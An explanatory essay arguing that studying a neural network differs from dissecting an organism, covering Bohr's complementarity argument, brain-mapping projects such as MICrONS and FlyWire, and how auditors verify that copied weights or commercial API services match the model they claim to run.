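# Why studying a neural network is not like dissecting an organism: copying, reading and replaying a model

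## What is the dissection analogy, and what does it imply for neural networks?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the layout of the arithmetic, but an automatic process called training adjusts the numbers in it, billions of them in a large system, until the outputs fit a great many examples. The finished network may translate a letter or recognise a face, but its makers still cannot say in much detail how it does so. Interpretability research looks for the answer inside the network. Auditors, who check whether an AI system has the properties its developer claims, have a practical interest in this research because a system that behaves well in tests may still behave badly elsewhere.

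The dissection analogy likens such work to opening an animal. An anatomist can cut a frog open to see how it is put together, but the frog on the table no longer does most of what made it worth studying. Some conclude that a neural network must pose the same difficulty. As a general argument, this runs:

1. To know fully how a thing works, one must take it apart.
2. Taking an organism apart kills it.
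3. A trained neural network resembles an organism.
4. So opening a trained network destroys or changes what the auditor wanted to study.

The analogy has some merit. Barrett, Morcos and Macke, in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), point out that neuroscientists and researchers in deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) face the similar problem of explaining how large numbers of connected elements transform a stimulus in stages until the network can recognise an object. Chris Olah, who studies the insides of artificial networks, calls comparisons with biology underrated in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional view was that nobody could work out what went on inside these "black boxes".

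An organism and a neural network can be hard to understand for similar reasons without both being fragile. Dissection kills an organism because its parts keep one another working, and cutting interrupts this. Looking inside a network would be destructive in the same way only if it interrupted something in the network too.

### Destroying, disturbing, and getting only one look

The term "dissection" combines three problems that can occur separately. First, studying an animal can destroy it, leaving no behavior to observe. Second, the animal may survive, but the instrument can alter what it records, as when an electrode injures the tissue around its tip. Third, the observation may be impossible to repeat. A hidden camera may film a young bird's first sight of a hawk without disturbing the bird, but nobody can film that first sight again because the bird now remembers it.

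Destruction, disturbance and the inability to repeat an experiment also have different remedies. If a specimen is destroyed, researchers can use another that is similar enough. A gentler instrument reduces disturbance. Repeating an experiment on the same subject is much harder in biology, because the subject has to be returned to its earlier state.

It also matters whether the investigator is studying a kind or an individual. A biologist with a thousand mice of one inbred strain can lose one and still answer the question, which is usually about mice in general. An auditor normally has a question about one particular network, and a similar network trained separately can't substitute for it.

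### Bohr's argument and Popper's reply

The best-known scientific version of the claim that full knowledge of a living thing would kill it comes from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. He addressed a congress on light therapy in Copenhagen in August 1932, and the journal *Nature* printed the lecture in two parts the following year. In the second part of *Light and Life*, Bohr (1933) turned from the new physics of the atom to what physics can explain about living things.

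Bohr based the analogy on an experiment with light. When light reaches a screen by two different paths, it forms a pattern of bright and dark regions. If the experimenter blocks one path to be certain which way the light went, the pattern disappears. Bohr called two descriptions complementary when both are needed, but each requires an experimental setup that rules out the other.

The full lecture, which Filip Grygar translated into Czech as *Světlo a život* (2012), applies this to animals. Bohr reasoned that nature shows the same regularities under the same conditions, so biologists who could analyse an organism as far as physicists had analysed the atom should not expect to find anything foreign to inorganic matter. But biologists have to keep their subject alive, a restriction physicists don't face. An investigation thorough enough to describe what single atoms contribute to an animal's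 vital functions would undoubtedly kill the animal. Every experiment on a living thing must therefore leave some uncertainty about its physical condition, and Bohr suggested that this uncertainty is just large enough to hide the organism's last secrets. Biology would then have to accept life as an elementary fact and start from there. He added that an organism constantly takes in and gives off matter, so nobody can even say which atoms belong to it.

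In a 1955 lecture included in *Atomic Physics and Human Knowledge*, Bohr still expected any experiment that defined an organism's functioning with the precision of atomic physics to be "incompatible with the display of life". He put less emphasis on killing the organism in his last public address, summarised in *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025). There he held that biology's task could not be to account for every atom's motion, and he presented the description of the atoms alongside the description of the organism's activity as a whole.

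Bohr's argument is narrower than the premise that taking an organism apart kills it, because it concerns single atoms. In the same lecture, he explained that ordinary mechanics works well for bodies made of very many atoms, including the physicist's own measuring instruments, because their quantum effects can usually be neglected. A cell of computer memory is such a body, so even if his argument holds for frogs, it gives no reason to think that reading a stored number must corrupt it.

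One of the critics was very probably the philosopher Karl Popper. *Atomic theory and biology* (2012), in *New Zealand Science Review*, consists of notes on an informal talk to a group in a medical school. The attribution rests on an editor's footnote, which quotes Popper's later change of mind about one of the points in the talk. The speaker restates Bohr's thought in terms of machines. To describe completely how a machine works, we would have to take it apart and put it back together. An organism would not survive this, so complete knowledge of an organism is impossible.

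He finds the idea interesting but objects that there is no good evidence that investigation would kill the organism. Investigators already use X-rays and electrical methods on living subjects, and organisms may be robust enough to withstand full investigation. He also doubts that disturbing an organism has the same significance as disturbing an atom, since the disturbance of a cell may happen at quite a crude level.

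An X-ray can change an animal without killing it, since rays ionise living tissue and cause mutations, as the speaker discusses elsewhere in the same talk. The X-ray example in Popper's reply, if the reply is his, therefore counters the claim that observing an organism inevitably destroys it, but not the claim that observing it disturbs it. According to the talk, biological observations are also hard to repeat because experimenters may control the conditions outside an organism but cannot be sure of those inside it, which depend on its life history. They therefore have to work with statistics over many individuals.

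Another of his objections is relevant to neural networks, although he had living things in mind. Learning to produce life reliably in a test tube would not by itself explain how the organism functions, just as Beethoven could write a symphony without being able to explain how it affects a listener. The makers of neural networks are in roughly the same position, able to produce a working network without being able to explain how it works.

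Later biology did not go the way Bohr had hoped. Max Delbrück, a physicist whom the 1932 lecture drew into biology, thought complementarity might be found in the copying of genes. Then James Watson and Francis Crick discovered the double helix, and gene copying turned out to have a biochemical explanation. Balorda (2023), in *Reductionism Debate in Molecular Biology*, reports no clear consensus on whether anything has confirmed the Bohr–Delbrück idea, and adds that biologists seem to have found no phenomenon that resists at least an approximate physical explanation. Much of the progress toward such explanations came from breaking cells open, because dead specimens can teach researchers a great deal about a kind of organism as long as there are more of that kind.

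### A network small enough to work out by hand

Whether studying a network damages it depends on what the network consists of, which is easier to see in a toy example than in a large one. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. A toy language model might take one of two tokens, "dog" or "cat", and score two possible next tokens, "barks" and "purrs".

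Training set this model's twelve numbers. Four represent the animals, with "dog" as the pair (2, 1) and "cat" as (1, 2). Another four belong to two neurons, each of which computes a small sum. Neuron A takes 1 times the first number of the pair minus 0.5 times the second. Neuron B takes −1 times the first plus 1 times the second. Both replace a negative result with zero. The last four numbers turn the neurons' results into scores, which are 2A − B for "barks" and 0.5A + 3B for "purrs".

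| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Score for "barks" | Score for "purrs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | −2 + 1 = −1, so 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| "cat" | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 + 2 = 1 | −1 | 3 |
| "dog", with B set to 1 by hand | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.75 |

The twelve numbers are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same whichever animal is the input. The results in the neuron columns are activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes for a particular input. One run from the input token to the scores is a forward pass, and the scores are called logits. A real language model has billions of weights and takes in long passages, where earlier tokens influence what it computes for later ones. To write text, the software uses the scores to pick a token, adds it to the passage and runs another forward pass.

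Taking this network apart means listing its twelve weights and copying out the neuron columns, which doesn't use anything up. The computer has to read every weight from memory to score both animals, and an auditor who prints the weights just reads them again. The list is also complete, whereas Bohr thought no list of an animal's atoms could be. If the auditor wants to see "dog" again, the same arithmetic gives 3 and 0.75 again, though large models can show small rounding differences between runs.

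In the last row of the table, by contrast, someone has set neuron B to 1, and the model now prefers "purrs" for a dog. Researchers call this an intervention. It deliberately disturbs the computation, but only for that run. The weights don't change, and B is 0 again on the next pass with "dog".

Understanding a neural network still requires taking it apart, but that step is easy and does not by itself explain how the network works. In the toy model, anyone can see that neuron A responds to dogs and neuron B to cats. In a model with billions of weights, an auditor may have every number and still have no idea what they do together.

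### What a neuroscientist would envy

Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists six practical advantages of studying artificial networks over brains. He specializes in networks and admits that he knows little about neuroscience, so he describes the biological side of the comparison as an outsider.

Several items on the list concern access. A neuroscientist can record from only a limited number of neurons, with limited choice of which ones, and can test only so many stimuli. In an artificial network, it is not unusual to record how every neuron responds to millions of images. The recordings have no noise, the connections do not weaken with use, and a researcher who recorded the wrong neurons can return to the same unchanged network and record others. Neuroscientists also work hard to map the connectome, the graph of which neurons connect to which, but even a complete map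 would not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. An artificial network's weights show both. Olah argues that a patient reader can find algorithms directly in the weights, a claim *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had already made about networks that classify images.

Being able to study the same network matters as much as having access to its parts. When a neuroscientist reports an interesting neuron, colleagues elsewhere cannot examine that neuron, and the discoverer will soon lose access to it too, because probes have to come out, animals die and neurons change over time. But everyone who studies InceptionV1, an image network, has an identical copy. Olah and his collaborators call unit 4c:447 a car detector, and anyone with the network can check that claim.

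Another problem is telling cause from correlation. A neuron that responds to pictures of dogs might be detecting the head, an ear, the fur, or something that often appears alongside dogs. To find out, researchers can start from random noise and gradually adjust the image to strengthen the neuron's response. Whatever appears in the image is there because it strengthened the response. If a whole dog's head appears, with eyes and ears in place, the neuron detects heads, whereas a lone eye suggests that it detects only part of one. Olah notes that the constraints researchers impose to keep these images legible also shape the result.

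Researchers can also switch off neurons in a neural network. Neuroscientists can temporarily silence or activate neurons with optogenetics, but in a network the step is trivial and can target single weights. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* cites one study that removed trees and windows from generated pictures by disabling particular neurons, and another that made a game-playing agent unable to detect one type of enemy while leaving its other skills intact.

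The remaining advantage, a small number of distinct neurons, has held up less well over time. Image networks reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, which greatly reduces the number of distinct neurons. Olah compares the roughly 1,000 used for early vision in InceptionV1 with some 150 million neurons in the corresponding area of the human brain, and concludes that researchers can simply study every one in the network. Language models also reuse weights across the positions in a text, but the large ones have far too many distinct neurons for anyone to study individually. Olah ends by saying that in these experiments he doesn't have to weigh animal suffering against the value of the research, although he thinks it worth asking whether networks themselves might at some point deserve moral consideration.

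A thought experiment known among AI safety researchers takes these advantages away. An alien hands over a collection of AIs, some about as capable as a rat and some as capable as a person. Each is unique, and the data that trained it is gone. They run all the time, and nobody can copy them, back them up, pause them or rerun them on a different input. They have no digital interface, so researchers must open the hardware and insert electrodes, at most ten per machine. Every operation may do permanent damage. The electrodes are much bigger than the circuits and pick up only an average of the activity around them. The question is how far researchers would get in a few decades with 1960s technology.

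Most readers will guess not far, but the description fits the brain. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found that a current through certain regions of a rat's brain acted as a reward and changed what the rat did, and ten years later Robert Heath reported similar results in people. The thought experiment's author concluded that brains must be much easier to interpret than the artificial networks of the day, and that engineers could therefore build more interpretable networks. That does not quite follow, because far more effort had gone into studying brains, and striking results get more attention than failures. Human subjects can also help researchers, for instance by telling a few truths and a few lies on request to calibrate a lie detector. And a region that roughly matches "reward" is far from something an auditor could safely rely on. The electrode results do count against the assumption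 that access alone determines how well a system can be understood, because Olds and Milner had almost none of the advantages on Olah's list and still learned something about what motivates a rat.

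## What do biologists lose when they open an organism?

Biologists still have to kill an animal to map the complete wiring of its brain, but they can watch its neurons at work, or briefly switch some of them off, without killing it. The dissection analogy groups these experiments together, although they differ greatly in how much they harm the animal.

### From living brain to wiring diagram

Neurons pass most of their signals to one another at synapses, contacts so small that mapping all of them normally requires an electron microscope. The way this microscope works determines most of what happens to the tissue. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call the procedure "inherently destructive" in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of efforts to reproduce brains in software.

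Brain tissue decays soon after its blood supply stops, so technicians first fix it with formaldehyde and glutaraldehyde, which bind its proteins together and hold its structures in place. In a mouse, the fixative goes in through the heart. For *Wiring variations that enable and constrain neural computation in a sensory microcircuit*, experimenters kept a fly on ice until it stopped moving, then submerged it in fixative and opened its head so that the liquid could reach the brain. Fixation kills the animal before anyone slices its brain, because the chemical bonds that preserve the shape of a synapse also stop it from working.

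Technicians next stain the tissue, because an electron microscope shows heavy atoms much better than light ones, and cell membranes consist mostly of light ones. They soak the tissue in compounds of osmium and lead, which make the outlines of the cells visible. They then replace the water with resin, which hardens into a block firm enough for a diamond knife to cut into slices about 40 nanometres thick. A stack of about 2,500 slices would be as thick as a sheet of paper.

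After the microscope has photographed every slice, software lines up the pictures, follows each neuron from one slice to the next and marks the synapses. It makes mistakes, such as separating a branch from its cell or joining it to the wrong one, and people correct these by hand in a step called proofreading.

Killing the animal has the advantage that fixed tissue keeps still, and Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a laboratory can take as long as it likes to image it. But the images show little about the molecules at each synapse, which help determine how strongly one neuron affects another.

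### One mouse and one fly

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for, say, the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) present a first draft of this in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. For their project, MICrONS, they recorded neural activity in a living mouse and then mapped the wiring of the same piece of its brain.

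The mouse carried a gene for GCaMP, a protein that glows when a neuron fires and calcium enters it. Surgeons replaced a small disc of the mouse's skull with glass. Over 14 sessions, the mouse walked on a treadmill with its head held still and watched clips from *The Matrix*, sports videos and artificial patterns, while a microscope recorded the glow of an estimated 75,909 neurons in its visual cortex.

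The mouse then travelled by overnight air freight to a second laboratory, where technicians perfused it with fixative. Cutting the tissue into 27,972 slices took 12 days, with people watching around the clock. The team still lost several slices in a row because of two mishaps, one of which happened when the knife bumped the block. Nobody could cut those slices again, so the team left that end of the block, more than a quarter of the slices, out of the reconstruction. Five electron microscopes ran for about six months and produced two petabytes of images, in which software found 524 million synapses.

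The team also had to find the recorded neurons again in the dead tissue. Experts picked out nearly 3,000 landmarks, mostly cell bodies and forks in blood vessels, that appeared in both sets of images. Using these, they matched 15,439 neurons by hand. Automatic methods matched more than twice as many and agreed with the experts about 84% of the time, or 90% after the team dropped the least certain matches.

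Biologists can get both the activity and the wiring of the same neurons if they record the activity first, so the two experiments are not complementary in Bohr's sense. But the mouse is dead by the time they have the wiring diagram, so they can't use the diagram to plan a new experiment on one of its neurons. The diagram also shows the wiring at fixation, which came after the recordings. It remains unfinished. By September 2024 proofreaders had made more than a million corrections, but only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output.

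FlyWire covers an entire brain, but only its structure. Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues cut the brain of one female fruit fly into 7,062 slices and took about 21 million pictures, 106 terabytes in all (*A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster*, 2018). Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues used these pictures to reconstruct 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them (*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, 2024). Proofreading took about 33 person-years. The brain has around 130 million synapses, but many lie on fragments that nobody has yet attached to a neuron. The map also leaves out electrical synapses, where current passes directly between cells, because the images are not sharp enough to identify them.

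The fly is gone, but the images of it are public, and laboratories and volunteers around the world have worked on them. This partly provides the shared access that Olah found lacking in neuroscience. Colleagues elsewhere can examine the shape and connections of the same neuron, though they can't watch it fire.

### Recording from a living brain

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can image the brain through a microscope without surgery. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025), in *ZAPBench*, recorded 71,721 neurons in a six-day-old larva for about two hours. Patterns moving beneath the fish prompted it to swim while a thin sheet of laser light swept through its brain and a camera captured the whole volume every 914 milliseconds. Panier, Romano and colleagues (2013), in *Fast functional imaging of multiple brain regions in intact zebrafish larvae*, estimated that older microscopes,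 which scan point by point, could record about a thousand neurons, or 1–2% of the larva's brain, at five images per second.

Lueckmann and colleagues call their recording whole-brain activity, but Zanichelli and colleagues reserve that term for recordings that capture more than 90% of the neurons at once, which nobody has achieved in any animal. They put the best coverage at about 80% in larval zebrafish and about 50% in *C. elegans*, a worm with some 300 neurons. The largest recording in mice, of about a million neurons, covers roughly 1% of the brain. Most such recordings capture 1 to 30 three-dimensional images per second, which is too slow to separate individual nerve impulses. GCaMP also measures activity only indirectly, because it responds to calcium rather than to the voltage across the cell membrane.

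All these methods disturb the animal to some extent. GCaMP is a foreign protein that works by binding calcium, which the neuron needs for its own signals. The laser light is visible, so the microscope in *A cerebellar internal model calibrates a feedback controller involved in sensorimotor control* included a paper screen to shield the fish's eyes. Movement blurs the picture, so many experimenters restrain their animals. The larvae in *Structural and Functional Organization of Visual Responses in the Inferior Olive* spent a few seconds in a paralysing toxin before the experimenters embedded them in gel.

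But experimenters can reduce the disturbance. In *Decoding locomotion from population neural activity in moving C. elegans*, the worms crawled freely while a microscope imaged their heads six times a second. Experimenters can also limit the worms' exposure to light. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, sessions of 5 to 15 minutes over several days add up to a few hours of recording per worm without severely harming it.

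### Switching neurons off and on again

To find out what a group of neurons does, biologists once had to destroy it and see what the animal could no longer do. With optogenetics, they can switch the neurons on or off temporarily instead. They give selected neurons a gene for a protein that moves charged particles across the cell membrane in response to light. Depending on the protein, this makes the neuron fire or keeps it silent. The neuron soon works normally again once the light goes off, so researchers can compare the same animal with the light on and off. Cooling a patch of brain also silences it until it warms up, but cooling works more slowly and affects every cell in the area.

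Experiments of this kind can find things that a wiring diagram omits. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one in which researchers used light to activate neurons in the heads of living worms and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the anatomy did not predict, because neurons also release chemical messengers outside their synapses.

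An intervention's result can be hard to interpret even if the intervention can be undone. The Transmitter's *Trading places* cites evidence from machine learning that silencing part of a network can lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part, and it extends this warning to neuroscience.

### The same film, ten times

In every MICrONS session, the mouse watched the same minute of film ten times. For each neuron, the team compared the response to one showing with the average response to the other nine. Some neurons responded much the same way each time and others did not. Poor imaging can make a neuron's responses vary, but so can the mouse losing interest in the film.

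The team therefore measured the mouse's running speed and pupil size, both signs of alertness. Bae and colleagues advise accounting for changes in an animal's physiological state when comparing recordings from different times. Such measurements help explain why two responses differ, but they cannot return the mouse to its state before the first showing.

An animal also learns during an experiment. For the first ten minutes of the *ZAPBench* recording, the experimenters varied how far the scene moved with each stroke of the fish's tail, and the fish adjusted its effort. They wanted to see it adapt, but as a result, the brain they recorded later had experience that it lacked at the start.

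The closest researchers can come to rerunning a mouse is running a computer model of some of its neurons. Bae and colleagues describe a "functional digital twin" of their mouse, an artificial neural network that predicts how the recorded neurons respond to video. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes how the network was trained on the mouse's responses to natural videos. Researchers can give the model the same clip as often as they like, or one the mouse never saw. But it reproduces only the responses of those neurons, and only approximately.

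### Inbred strains, clones and cell lines

When the same animal cannot go through an experiment twice in the same state, biologists can use another that closely resembles it. They produce inbred strains by mating brothers with sisters for many generations, until the animals have almost the same genes. The FlyWire fly came from a cross between two genetically uniform laboratory strains, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. Most *C. elegans* fertilise themselves, so the worms in a laboratory population are naturally close to being clones.

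Even so, genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses, as Zanichelli and colleagues note. For flies, *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares FlyWire with a partial map of another fly's brain. The neuron types and strong connections largely matched, and a connection of more than ten synapses in one fly was very likely to appear in the other. But the exact strength of connections was "surprisingly variable within and across animals", and in a region that flies need for learning and memory, FlyWire had almost twice as many cells of the most common type as the other map.

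Dorkenwald and colleagues conclude that a map of one fly's brain should be useful for studying any normal member of the species. Bae and colleagues are less willing to generalize from one mouse to another. A cell type in a fly often consists of a few neurons that do the same job in every individual, whereas one in a mammal includes a huge number of neurons that respond to different things. Bae and colleagues therefore wanted both the activity and the wiring of the same neurons.

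Cell lines, populations of cells that keep dividing in a dish, give biologists far more near-copies than breeding does. But the cells still accumulate mutations, and they don't show the kind of behavior an animal does. Genes also don't carry over what happened to an individual during its life, so a clone of the MICrONS mouse would not share the original's experience of seeing *The Matrix*.

### Which of the harms are unavoidable?

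Biologists no longer have to kill an animal to record its neurons or test what they do. They still have to kill it to get a complete map of its synapses, but only because current tools require it. Synapses are far larger than the single atoms Bohr had in mind, and his argument doesn't rule out an instrument that could map them in a living brain.

Some disturbance is probably unavoidable, since any signal has to get out of the tissue somehow, but better tools should reduce it further in worms and fish. For mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues expect that physical constraints will make it extremely difficult to record every neuron in the brain in the foreseeable future.

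Biologists cannot repeat an experiment on the same animal in the same state, because living through the experiment changes the animal. Of the limits they face, this one comes closest to holding in principle, since gentler instruments would not remove it. Biologists cannot undo the change because they have neither a full record of the animal's earlier state nor a way to restore that state in living tissue.

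## What exactly is copied, and is the copy the system people use?

Unlike a cloned mouse, a copy of a neural network keeps what the original learned, because the results of training are stored as weights in a file, which a computer can copy like any other file.

### What a complete copy contains

The weight file is by far the largest part of a network, but nobody can run the network from that file alone. A reader given only the twelve numbers of the toy model that scores "barks" and "purrs" could not tell which four stand for the animals or how the neurons combine the rest. In a real network, the architecture code supplies this information by specifying which numbers to multiply and add, and in which order. A language model also needs its tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and gives each token a number. With the wrong tokenizer, "dog" could reach the network as the number for "cat". Models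 made for conversation also come with a template that joins the messages into one sequence of tokens and marks where each speaker begins.

Whoever runs the copy must also know its number format. The sixteen bits 0011111110000000 stand for 1 in one common format and 1.875 in another. The format determines the file size too. A model of 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

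Developers who publish a model's weights do not always take the same care over whatever else is needed to run the model. The programmer Simon Willison complained on his weblog in August 2025 that such models tend to be released as an "opaque set of model weights", with at best rough instructions for running them on one kind of system.

### How a checksum shows that two files match

Two files are bitwise identical if every stored bit is the same. An investigator with both files on one machine can compare them from beginning to end. If the files are in different places, the investigator can compare their checksums instead of sending 140 GB.

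SHA-256, a widely used checksum method, computes a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters, from the whole file. The same file always gives the same checksum. Changing a single bit among the 1.12 trillion in the example changes about half the checksum's bits. Different files can share a checksum in principle, because there are more possible files than checksums. But the chance that two given files share one by accident is about 1 in 2<sup>256</sup>, and nobody has found a way to produce such a pair on purpose. For practical purposes, matching checksums therefore prove that the files are bitwise identical.

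An auditor who downloads a model needs the developer's own checksum from a source they trust, because a matching checksum alone doesn't show where the files came from. Checksums can also differ even when the weights are the same, since saving the same numbers in another order changes the checksum.

### Breaking a copy and keeping the original

An investigator with a second copy of the 140 GB file can delete a tenth of the weights to see which abilities disappear, or retrain the model until it behaves quite differently. The original file stays unchanged, which its checksum can confirm. If the experiment goes wrong, the investigator can make another copy and start again.

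In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) made 290 altered copies of five language models to test a method for detecting such changes. They fine-tuned some copies, which means training a finished model a little further, in the mildest cases on a single example. In others they deleted anything from about a thousandth of the weights to all of them, or added random noise to every weight. They compared each copy with its intact original, using thousands of responses from both. An equivalent experiment in biology would need hundreds of animals that were identical in every detail, including every synapse.

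Copying a network avoids the first harm in the dissection analogy, the destruction of the specimen. It also lets an auditor study the particular network in question, which is usually what an audit requires, because the copy has the same weights. Copying does not prevent an instrument from disturbing a network as it runs, since the instrument could disturb a run of the copy just as easily. Copying the weights is also not enough to repeat a run exactly, because two runs with the same weights can still differ.

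### Why the same weights can give a different product

Most people use a model only through a deployed system, which combines the weights with serving software, instructions, filters, memory and tools. Companies can change any of these and keep the model's name.

Engineers can also compress the weights, which is called quantization. They might store each weight in four bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.537 is stored as 5 and read back as 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The example file shrinks from 140 GB to about 35 GB, plus a little for the scales. But nearly every weight is now slightly different, so the result is strictly a different network, with a different checksum. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) warns that such a version often keeps the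 original's name, although compression can measurably reduce accuracy on tasks that need precise numerical reasoning.

Some companies are open about compression. When VESSL AI released *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, a smaller version of a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it put the number format in the name and gave the group size, 128 weights, in a configuration file. But the operators of *compar:IA* (2026), a French government website where people compare chatbots, write that some hosting companies may serve versions at 8 bits or fewer without explicitly disclosing it. Sometimes the developer intends a model to use fewer bits. Moonshot prepared its Kimi K2 Thinking model for 4-bit weights during fine-tuning, which reduced the file to 594 GB, compared with 1 terabyte for an earlier model, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models*.

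The software that runs a model, called an inference engine, can affect its answers even when the weights are the same. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, counted 200 inference engines and tested five of them against a reference program. They used the same weights, number format and type of processor, sent one request at a time and always took the highest-scoring token. One model with 7 billion weights solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference program and 61.9% on the Ollama engine. The same model's vulnerability to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines.

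Gaps this large were unusual. Excluding Ollama, the spread on the mathematics problems was about 5 points, and a model with 30 billion weights varied by less than a tenth of a point on the same problems. Pape and colleagues attribute the differences partly to default settings, which engineers can correct, and partly to small numerical deviations that build up as the model writes.

A mistake in the template can do more damage than either. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer's test of how well Moonshot's Kimi K2 called tools, such as a search function, when run on the vLLM engine. The developer's setup made 218 valid calls, compared with about 1,290 on Moonshot's own service. The main cause was that the prompt lacked the marker at its end that signals the start of the model's turn. Without it, the model often continued the user's text instead of answering. After Moonshot corrected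 the template and its settings, valid calls rose to around 1,000. The weights were not at fault, so a checksum of the weight file would not have detected the problem.

The remaining gap came largely from software that Moonshot runs around the model. Before a conversation reaches Kimi K2, Moonshot's service rewrites the labels of earlier tool calls into the format the model expects. Another component, the "Enforcer", prevents the model from calling a tool that the user has not offered. Neither is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights is studying a model that makes mistakes the official product does not.

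Moonshot later released a set of tests for companies that host its models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd results users had reported to wrong sampling settings, but also reports widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and those of other hosts. Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but independent tests also found differences between services. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering the open model gpt-oss-120B and found a gap of 9.5 points between the best and worst on a mathematics competition, and 4.8 points on a broader mix of tests. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that providers also differ in speed and in how much text a model can take in at once.

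Many companies also start every conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions that users normally don't see. At first, *compar:IA* ran open models without one, while the commercial models usually came with their makers' instructions. Its operators suspect that this put the open models at a disadvantage. They also can't tell whether an answer from a closed commercial service comes from the model alone or whether other software has edited it or sent the question elsewhere.

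A service can also send a request to a different model from the one the user chose, which is called routing. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI announced in its changelog that requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights would now go to a different Mistral model with 14 billion. Filters can also block a question before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. Users may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from a filter or from the model.

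### Testing which model a service runs

An auditor who has the original weights can check a commercial service by comparing its answers with those of their own copy. The answers will not match word for word, because language models usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares two whole collections of answers to test whether they could plausibly have come from the same source.

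It first measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are, by counting the positions at which they have the same token or letter. From these counts it computes a distance called the Maximum Mean Discrepancy:

distance = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two service answers) − 2 × (average similarity of one reference and one service answer)

Suppose each answer is a single word. The reference weights produce "barks" 80% of the time and "purrs" 20%, while the service produces "barks" 60% of the time and "purrs" 40%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two service answers with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and a reference answer and a service answer with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. If the service also produced "barks" 80% of the time, all three probabilities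 would be 0.68 and the distance would be zero.

When the number of answers is limited, even two sets from the same model will be some distance apart by chance. Gao and colleagues measured this chance distance by repeatedly comparing the reference model with itself. They counted a service as different only if its distance from the reference model was larger than chance would explain. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected changes such as compressing the model or adding hidden watermarks to its text about 77% of the time.

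"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports a test, run in the summer of 2024, of 31 endpoints, the addresses to which customers' software sends its requests. Nine companies ran the endpoints, each of which offered one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints failed, even though an endpoint passed if its answers matched those of the published weights at either full or 16-bit precision. One company's version of a Llama model gave answers about as far from those of Meta's weights as the answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Only two of the nine companies disclosed that they used techniques that could alter the answers.

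A flagged endpoint may have compressed weights, a fault in its settings or another model behind it, and the test cannot tell which. A pass is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Together AI was one of the two companies that disclosed such techniques, in its case compression, yet its endpoints passed every test. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which the paper declares.)

### Providers who may be trying to hide something

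Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, considered how a dishonest company might send only some requests to a cheaper model, or recognise well-known test questions and reserve the real model for those. Asking the model its name doesn't help much, because a hidden instruction can make it give a different one. The researchers trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its compressed version, but accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. Gao and colleagues' test also did poorly on smaller models, usually detecting compression less than 20% of the time, far below what the original simulations had suggested. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a method intended to be harder for a provider to recognise and evade.

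Cai and colleagues had more success with log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. Some services return a few of these with each answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, who built the 290 variants, also relied on them. Their method sends the single letter "x" repeatedly and watches for shifts in the average log probabilities of the next token. In many cases, this detected even one step of fine-tuning. They then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at one company, Fireworks, and 11 across 71 at another, Chutes.

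Most services do not return log probabilities. For these, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, searched for prompts on which two tokens, such as "barks" and "purrs", almost tie for the highest score. A tiny change to the model can then break the tie. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed persistently. One was the Mistral model that Together AI had replaced, so the method can find a real substitution, but the other seven changes may include harmless software updates.

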